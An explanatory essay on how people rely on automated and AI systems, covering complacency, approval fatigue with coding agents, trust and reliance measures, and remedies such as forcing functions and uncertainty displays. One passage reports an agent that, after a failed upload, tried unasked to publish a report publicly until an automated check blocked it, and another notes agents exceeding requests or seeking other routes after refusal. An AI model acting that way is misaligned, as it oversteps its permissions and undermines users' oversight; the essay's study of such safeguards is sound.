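Moray and Inagaki argue that an operator who monitors several automated systems can't watch all of them continuously, so she has to sample each one. She should look less often at a system that seldom fails. If it fails between two looks, she will miss the failure even if she sampled at the best possible rate. On their view, she is complacent only if she sampled less often than that. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their warning from 2000 that calling an operator complacent blames her for what may be the fault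 of "poor systems design".

A researcher who wants to show complacency therefore needs to know the best sampling rate, as well as how many failures people missed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they had grown complacent. The best strategy in this model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, unlike in the refunds example, so the standard depends heavily on the task and on the costs the modeller assigns.

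Parasuraman and Manzey defend the concept of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments. They explain complacency as a problem of attention that occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one, and that affects experts as well as novices. This answers part of the complaint about blame, since a person can run short of attention without being lazy. It also means that counting how often operators look isn't enough, because some have looked at information that contradicted the automation and still failed to take it in.

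The checking rule can accommodate both views. Moray and Inagaki are concerned with how many files the clerk checks, while Parasuraman and Manzey's account also applies to the share of errors she catches when she does. If the program errs 3% of the time, a £6 check has to catch at least half of the errors to be worth making. A clerk who opens all sixty files but is distracted by the telephone as she reads may catch fewer than half, and you couldn't tell this by counting her checks.

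Calling a mistake "complacency" can also obscure its cause. Aerossurance describes railway workers near Doncaster who had a near miss while walking back along a line with trains running. They had done the same safely earlier that day and assumed they could do it again. One safe walk is almost no evidence when the possible loss is a life. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, would ask whether people in such cases failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In the clerk's case, the first would mean having the wrong error rate in mind, and the second would mean not caring enough about the £400.

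### Limiting what can be lost

The office can often reduce the £400 loss. If the bank held each refund for two days and the office could recall it, the average loss might fall to £100, and the break-even error rate would rise from 1.67% to 6.67%. A program that is wrong 3% of the time would then cost £3 a file unchecked and £6.30 checked, so the clerk could stop checking it even though it was no more accurate than before.

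This is a more dependable way to save her time than persuading her to trust the program, because it works even if nobody knows the exact error rate. It also covers rare disasters that a sample of 199 files would almost certainly miss. A program with full access to the payment system could empty the account. If the office lets it pay only into bank accounts already on file, and no more than £500 at a time, the most it can lose in a single payment is £500, and a daily limit would stop a long series of such payments. NIST's rule of least privilege limits the damage in the same way, whether the cause is a thief or a fault.

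Limits of this kind matter more for AI agents, because an agent can do harm without giving a wrong answer. In one incident at Anthropic, the company's programming agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which nobody had asked it to do. An automated check blocked the attempt, but a reader who checked every figure in the report would have found nothing wrong. The user is therefore vulnerable to what the agent may do as well as to what it tells her.

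Permissions have gaps too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that agents sometimes did more than participants asked while staying within their permissions. After a refusal, an agent may also look for another way to do the same thing. A refund program with permission to edit customer records could correct the one date the clerk mentioned and then wrongly change forty others. A list of allowed actions wouldn't prevent this, but a record of the old dates would let the clerk restore them.

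Developers seem to want these limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use AI coding agents. It asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In practice, 53% restricted their agents' access, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% kept a log of what the agents did or audited it.

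### Approving without reading

Requiring a person to approve high-stakes actions is a sensible safeguard as long as that person reads the request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely to approve actions this way than the others (61% compared with 67%), a gap that chance could easily explain.

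Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve this way (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone does not seem to explain it. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise unusable, so the percentages may not hold for developers generally.

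According to Anthropic's records, users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so an experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

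The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within a session, since the stakes didn't change.

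People who stop reading approval requests may have good reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request contained too little information, such as a routine-looking command without the harmful contents of the script it ran. The participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggest that repeated approval can come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

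Approval fatigue also undermines the checking rule, which treats the detection rate as fixed. Each request makes the user a little less likely to read the next one, so asking about harmless actions raises the chance that she later approves a dangerous one by reflex. Even a 13.6% chance of stopping a £400 loss seems worth a two-second request, but that comparison leaves out the added risk from later approvals.

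Designers have tried several ways of asking users for permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that it cut permission requests by 84% by letting its agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed area where mistakes can't affect anything outside. This works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. Users can also choose to allow an action permanently, which saves effort but quietly widens what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes how rules that people write in advance may not fit the situation in which the agent later applies them.

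Another option is to ask people to approve a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more opinions about them, because plans involve matters of taste. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, which offers some support for giving people something concrete to read.

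*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends different levels of approval for different actions, with each request marked green, yellow or red according to how easily the user could undo the action. If she doesn't respond, the agent waits. This fits the checking rule well, because an action she can reverse in a minute puts little at risk and seldom needs her attention.

In the refunds office, the program could pay small amounts into known accounts after a two-day hold, and the clerk could check three of these payments a day at random. It would ask her to approve only large refunds and new bank accounts, and would show her the old and new account numbers side by side. If that came to four requests a day instead of sixty, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish within an hour.

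## Measuring whether reliance matches the system

The clerk has only four requests a day to approve, so she has time to look at each one properly. But her manager can't tell from her approvals alone whether she relies on the program as much as she should. He has to compare what she thinks and does with how well the program performs.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two ways trust can fit a system. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely their trust follows a particular part of the system, or a particular moment, instead of the whole system over a long period.

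A person can be right about systems on average and still have poor resolution. For example, two clerks might try three refund programs and estimate how often each one is right.

| Program's real accuracy | First clerk's estimate | Second clerk's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 98% | 82% | 88% |

The first clerk's estimates average 80%, close to the true average of 79%. But the programs differ by 38 points and her estimates by only 4, so she would rely on the worst program almost as much as on the best. The second clerk's estimates are always 10 points too low, but they span the full 38 points, so her manager could correct them by telling her to add 10.

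Specificity matters when a program is better at some jobs than others. The program that got 40% of cancelled policies wrong and everything else right was correct on 98% of files overall. A clerk who expects 98% accuracy on every file is calibrated to the program as a whole, but she trusts it far too much with cancellations, where it is right only 60% of the time. Lee and See call this a lack of functional specificity. They use "temporal specificity" for how quickly trust follows changes in capability. If an update on Tuesday makes the program worse, a clerk whose trust reflects only its long-run average will still trust its figures about as much on Friday.

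To measure calibration, the manager needs the program's accuracy and the clerk's estimate of it, on the same scale. To measure resolution, he needs both numbers for several programs, or for several types of file that differ in difficulty. He needs them for each job the program does to measure functional specificity, and at several points in time to measure temporal specificity. He can get the accuracy figures from an audit, and the clerk's estimate by asking her how many errors she expects in the next hundred refunds. Her general feeling of trust can't replace that estimate, because it can't be converted to percentage points.

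### What a trust questionnaire can measure

Researchers more often ask people how much they trust a system. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in a particular system is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and co-authors published in 2000. It has twelve statements, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the scale works for modern AI. They had 270 Americans read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or an app that diagnoses illness. Each description showed the system performing either well or badly. People who read about a system performing well gave it much higher scores, by at least 1.6 standard deviations for all three systems. In a second study, with another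 270 people, the researchers instead varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals, and the differences were about as large.

The scale can therefore detect that people trust a good system more than a bad one. But like a propensity score, it can't show whether they trust too much. If the clerk's average score is 5 out of 7 for a program that is right 98% of the time, nobody can say whether the score should have been 4 or 6.

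The scores also predicted what people said they would do. In the first study, a model that included trust scores, the version people had read, their propensity to trust and their personal details explained more than 70% of the variation in their intentions to follow the system. That is a high figure, but nobody had used the systems, and saying "I would follow the system's recommendation" is already close to saying you trust it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The two studies used different questions and tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The lower one is probably a better guide for a manager, who cares about what the clerk pays.

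A seemingly simpler approach is to ask people whether their trust is well calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each person chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated (a standardised association of 0.63), and those who thought their trust was better calibrated reported relying on the system more (0.60).

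Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed or record which ones people had chosen, so nobody can check whether they judged themselves correctly. He acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in that trust, even when it is excessive. That seems likely, because someone who thought she trusted a system too much would presumably have started trusting it less.

Questionnaires are still useful for tracking changes in trust. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version of the Trust in Automation Scale because twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly without disrupting the work. The manager could use it every day for a week after an update to see whether the clerk's trust changes, then compare the answers with the error log.

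### When the person and the system disagree

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of interpreting a score of 5, because they record what people do with right and wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a procedure with three steps. The person makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Since agreement alone doesn't show reliance, they calculate two scores from only the cases in which her first decision and the advice differ:

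*relative AI reliance = times she switches to the right answer ÷ times she was wrong and the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = times she keeps her right answer ÷ times she was right and the AI was wrong*

Suppose the clerk works out a batch of refunds before seeing the program's figures. In 40 cases she is wrong at first and the program is right, and she switches to its figure in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. In another 10 cases she is right and the program is wrong, and she keeps her own figure in 4 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. A perfect judge would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do so, because some errors have no pattern a person could spot.

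The second score is very uncertain. With only ten cases, a clerk who held firm in four might have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The procedure is also slow, because the clerk has to spend her ten minutes on a file before she sees the program's figure. The manager could use it in a trial, but it would be hard to use in daily work.

It also leaves out some mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used the same two scores in a task where lay people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. With three options, a person and an AI system can disagree and both be wrong, and neither score counts those cases. Refunds have the same problem, because there are many possible wrong amounts.

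*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments used the traditional definition, in which anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Ten others used the scores from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed each decision, including decisions where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The term "over-reliance" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

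Schemmer and colleagues tested their own scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced that verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
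| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The group with explanations switched to correct advice about nine percentage points more often, although the difference was only just significant. The two groups' trust scores were almost the same, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference.

People in the first column seem to have stuck with their first answer about seven times in ten, whatever the quality of the advice. They kept it 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 70.4% of the time when it was right (100% minus 29.6%). Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similarity of the two rates suggests otherwise. With explanations, people kept their answer 69.5% of the time when the AI was wrong and 61.1% when it was right, so they did discriminate a little.

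### Willingness to accept and discernment

A change in one score may reflect better judgement, or only a greater willingness to accept the system's output. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features the AI had used, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Reported alone, the first result could look like an improvement and the second like a failure.

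Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists it among the models that researchers can apply to trust. In this theory, each figure on the clerk's screen gives her an impression of how right it is. Correct figures look better on average, but some wrong figures look better than some correct ones. She accepts any figure that passes her cut-off, so if she lowers it, she accepts more figures of both kinds. Her discernment is the distance between her average impression of correct figures and her average impression of wrong ones, and moving the cut-off doesn't change it.

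If both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance is easy to calculate:

*d′ = z(share of right figures accepted) − z(share of wrong figures accepted)*

Here *z* turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. A *d′* of zero means the clerk can't tell right figures from wrong ones at all.

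Suppose one clerk accepts 95% of right figures and 85% of wrong ones. Her *d′* is 1.645 − 1.036, or about 0.61. A colleague accepts 56% of right figures and 32% of wrong ones, which gives 0.151 + 0.468, or about 0.62. The two are about equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones. The colleague lets through fewer than half as many wrong figures because she is more distrustful, and she also rejects 44% of the right ones.

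Which clerk makes more correct decisions depends on the program:

| | *d′* | Program right 95% of the time | Program right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right figures, 85% of wrong | 0.61 | 91% | 55% |
| Accepts 56% of right figures, 32% of wrong | 0.62 | 57% | 62% |

A manager who judged the two clerks by accuracy would prefer the first when the program is good and the second when it is poor, although neither clerk has changed. Either clerk, shown a right figure and a wrong one side by side, would pick the right one about two times in three. For the people who judged language models' answers in the study by Steyvers and co-authors, the rate was about six in ten, which corresponds to a *d′* of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

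Measuring *d′* requires many wrong figures. A program that is right 98% of the time produces one wrong figure in every fifty files, so the manager would have to audit about 2,500 files to see how the clerk treats fifty errors. He could instead plant errors in old files. If he planted too many, she might notice and become warier. In theory, that would change her cut-off but not her *d′*, which is a good reason to report *d′* from such a test rather than the share of errors she caught.

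### Separating the two kinds of loss

A *d′* of 0.6 doesn't show how much the clerk's poor discernment worsens her decisions, or whether she'd do better by following the program more often. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, work this out by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They begin with a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who look at the mistakes in such experiments often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

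The clerk with 50 disagreements has this problem. She made the right decision in 34 of them, switching correctly in 30 and holding firm correctly in 4. If she had followed the program every time, she would have been right in 40, so she relied on it too little, but she also relied on it too much when she accepted 6 of its 10 wrong figures.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The clerk did so in 36 of 50, or 72%. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right. Suppose 12 of the 50 files are cancelled policies, where the program is right 3 times and the clerk 9 times. In the other 38, the program is right 37 times. If the ideal decision-maker can see only which files are cancellations, she would use the clerk's figures for those 12 and the program's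 for the rest, and get 9 + 37 = 46 right.

| Decision-maker | Disagreements in which the program's figure wins | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 50 | 40 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 38 | 46 |
| Ideal decision-maker limited to the clerk's reliance level | 36 | 44.1 |
| The clerk | 36 | 34 |

The third row separates the two kinds of loss. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the program only 36 times, as the clerk did, would have to overrule it on two ordinary files and would lose about 1.9 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Discrimination loss is the further 10.1 right decisions that the clerk lost because she followed the program equally often but on the wrong files. Dividing both losses by 6, the most that anyone could gain over always following the program, gives 0.32 and 1.68.

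So the clerk relies on the program slightly too little. Correcting that would gain her at most two refunds, while learning where the program fails could gain her ten. Her two scores from Schemmer and colleagues' method couldn't show this, because they don't indicate what she could have known at the time.

Under Guo and colleagues' approach, a person over-relies if she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so accepting one figure that later turns out to be wrong doesn't count as over-reliance. They measure losses in whatever is at stake, so a manager could weight each file by the money involved. If the program and the clerk were equally likely to be right on every file, any level of reliance would do equally well.

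The method is harder to apply to a real experiment than to cancelled policies. When each case is a different piece of text, there are no repeated cases from which to estimate how likely the AI was to be right. In that case, Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the ideal decision-maker as if she knew the answer to each question, which makes people's discrimination losses look too large. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

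### Whether people improve on the system

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people used an AI system's verdicts to detect fake hotel reviews. Accepting every verdict would have done better than the participants did in all the versions they examined. The AI was so much better at the task that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' own opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI, however they behaved.

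Bansal and co-authors avoided this by choosing an AI system about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from a law school entrance test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Bansal and co-authors had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this caused little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

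In the third experiment, by Fogliato and co-authors, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. With AI advice, they did better than people alone when they gave a probability, but about the same when they had to answer yes or no. The same person can therefore look better or worse at using AI depending on the form of answer the researcher asks for.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and co-authors found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That average covers many tasks in which one side was much better than the other. On those tasks, the weaker side has little to add unless somebody can tell when it is right. The result therefore doesn't mean that people should never overrule an AI system.

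The choice of test cases affects these comparisons. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment normally judged 86% of reviews correctly, but they chose reviews so that it would be right on only half. People who were given explanations got 56.3% right, compared with 53.9% before they saw the advice and 50% for the AI. If they had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, but on an ordinary set of reviews, they would have got roughly 67% right, while accepting all the advice would have got them about 86%.

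A newer experiment also found that explanations led people to accept more advice without helping them judge it better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI that combines different kinds of input, such as text and images. Explanations raised the study's overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people got a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 when they got separate advice for each kind of input. But people corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, people can raise their overall score just by accepting more of it.

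These experiments may underestimate people who know their work. Of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used novices, about 45% used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system. A crowd worker who has never written a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI is right to call a review fake, whereas an experienced clerk knows that cancellations often cause trouble.

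The office could find out by giving its clerks a batch of old files in which the program's errors appear at their normal rate. It could then compare the accuracy of the program's figures, the figures the clerks reach on their own, and the amounts the clerks decide to pay after seeing both. If those final amounts are no more accurate than the program's figures, the clerks' approval is adding ten minutes to each file without improving the refunds.

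## Correcting reliance that is too high or too low

Suppose the test on old files shows that the clerk accepts most of the program's wrong figures and sometimes overrules right ones. Her manager could make her work out each refund before she sees the program's figure, put a warning on her screen, or train her on examples of its mistakes. Any of these might reduce wrong refunds just by making her accept fewer figures. A better remedy would also improve her discernment, so that she rejects more wrong figures without rejecting many right ones.

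### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an answer first can easily accept it without thinking the problem through. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this, for example by making the user commit to her own answer before she sees the system's. If the two differ, she has a reason to reconsider. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

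Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion and explanation. The second row of the table is estimated from the other results.

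| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was right | – | about 72% | about 67% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only about 5 points on questions where the AI was right, so it seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong as well as making them accept less of it. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If it had been right 95% of the time, with the same responses, the forcing group would have scored about four points lower than people who saw the advice at once. The forcing group also found the system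 more complex. The three forms of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait.

Committing to an answer can also make people stick to a wrong one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing an AI's analysis first with giving one's own first, using 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better. The AI alone averaged 87%, against 75% for clinicians using conventional resources, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore can't show how well deciding first protects people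 from bad advice.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites similar research, in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who diagnosed first corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions, but also gave up some correct ones.

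A person's initial answer can also influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An office that wants an independent second opinion should therefore not give a language model the clerk's figure until the model has produced its own.

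Some forcing methods require people to answer questions instead. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the what-if group, not against the control group or the group that did both.

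In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. But this analysis reverses the order of all four groups and which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If they did, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions questions. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

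*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. The methods were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first takes the clerk ten minutes a file, which is as much time as the program was supposed to save. It makes sense for the four requests a day that she has to approve anyway, or for a random sample, but not for the whole queue.

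### Warnings and disclaimers

An on-screen warning that the program can make mistakes is easy to add and may prompt the clerk to check. But she can't use it to decide which figure to check, because the same warning appears beside £412.60 whether that is right or wrong. If she responds by doubting every figure a little more, she will accept fewer right figures as well as fewer wrong ones.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance and medicine, suggests that people who see the same warning repeatedly may stop noticing it. Others may take the warning as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

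Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three remedies for over-reliance in a 2025 experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Four hundred people answered law school entrance exam questions or estimated quantities, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the uncertain parts of the answer highlighted, and some saw the reasoning without an explicit answer. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also followed good advice less often. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

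A disclaimer may still be worth having for someone who doesn't know that language models can generate made-up information, but once she knows this, she has little more to learn from it. Suppliers also have a reason to keep a disclaimer that nobody reads, because it protects them when a customer complains.

### Showing how uncertain the system is

A warning is more useful if it varies with the chance of error. Suppose three of the day's sixty figures are wrong, and the program marks ten files in red, including two of the wrong ones. If the clerk checks those ten and catches 90% of the errors in them, she will find 1.8 errors on average. Checking ten files at random would take the same 100 minutes, but she would find only 0.45 errors on average.

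*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier experiments which found that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance. For this to improve reliance, rather than just lower it for every answer, the uncertainty shown has to be accurate enough to separate good answers from bad, and people have to respond to the difference.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a display with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, and a rating and a traffic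 light for each recommendation.

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, the light's color depended on the average of three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

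This result is encouraging because it comes from a randomised trial with professionals and a recent model. But the 7.6-point gain combines the flawed and correct recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the physicians got better at telling them apart. Half of the recommendations were flawed, so becoming more suspicious of all of them could also have raised the average. The physicians who saw the light also saw the accuracy figure, so either might have produced the gain.

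The light may also work less well in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors in the study. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was also the model behind the recommendations, and a language model may find a planted error easier to spot than a mistake it would make itself.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help the clerk if it turns a ten-minute calculation into a one-minute check. The program might show the two payment dates, the fee and the policy clause it applied, each beside the page it came from. The check would then cost 60p instead of £6. If she still caught 90% of errors, it would be worth making whenever more than about 0.17% of figures were wrong.

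*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. A complete solution gives the user more to check, if she has the time and skill to follow it.

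Links to sources should also make a system's answers easier to check, but people have to read the sources correctly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians using CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

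| | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Took CORA's right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who thought a source supported CORA's answer moved towards that answer whether it was right or wrong. They followed CORA's right answers 12 percentage points more often than they abandoned their own right answers for its wrong ones. When they saw no support, the difference was 26 points. The citations apparently made them more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

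Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources, so other explanations are possible. Physicians who already found an answer convincing might have been more likely to rate its source as supportive, even though they were told to judge the two separately. The numbers in the bottom row are also small. It was reasonable to give the sources some weight, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. But a source can support a wrong answer, for instance by describing a similar disease. Similarly, a clerk who finds the quoted clause in a policy still has to check whether it applies to the customer.

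### Training on the system's mistakes

Training with deliberate errors exposes people to failures that they might otherwise not meet for months. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people who managed a simulated process plant with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information behind its diagnoses, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

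General lessons about AI may be even weaker protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by Qazi's team, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got its unaltered advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given the errors scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

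The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Trained physicians still did worse with bad advice than with good advice, and if the errors affected only the three flawed cases, they did about 28 points worse on those. Some of this loss comes from the lack of good advice rather than from automation bias, the researchers' term for uncritical acceptance. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT completely would probably have scored lower on those three cases than the group that got good advice. To measure how much harm the errors did, the trial would have needed a third group with no AI.

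Training might also help people take good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models after training in how to use them. The clerk would probably learn most from practicing on old files in which the program's figures are wrong about as often as usual. She would decide on each one and then see the answer. If she saw only errors, she might just learn that the program is bad.

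### Prompts when trust seems misplaced

A system could also show a cue only when the user seems to rely on it too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020) built such a cue in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. They compare the system's chance of success with the user's. If the user keeps choosing the system when she would do better herself, they infer that she trusts it too much and show her the cue.

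They tested the prompt with 116 people who flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could rely on the drone's inspection or look at the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began, and then only 50% of the time. People who inspected the pictures themselves were right more than 80% of the time throughout. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

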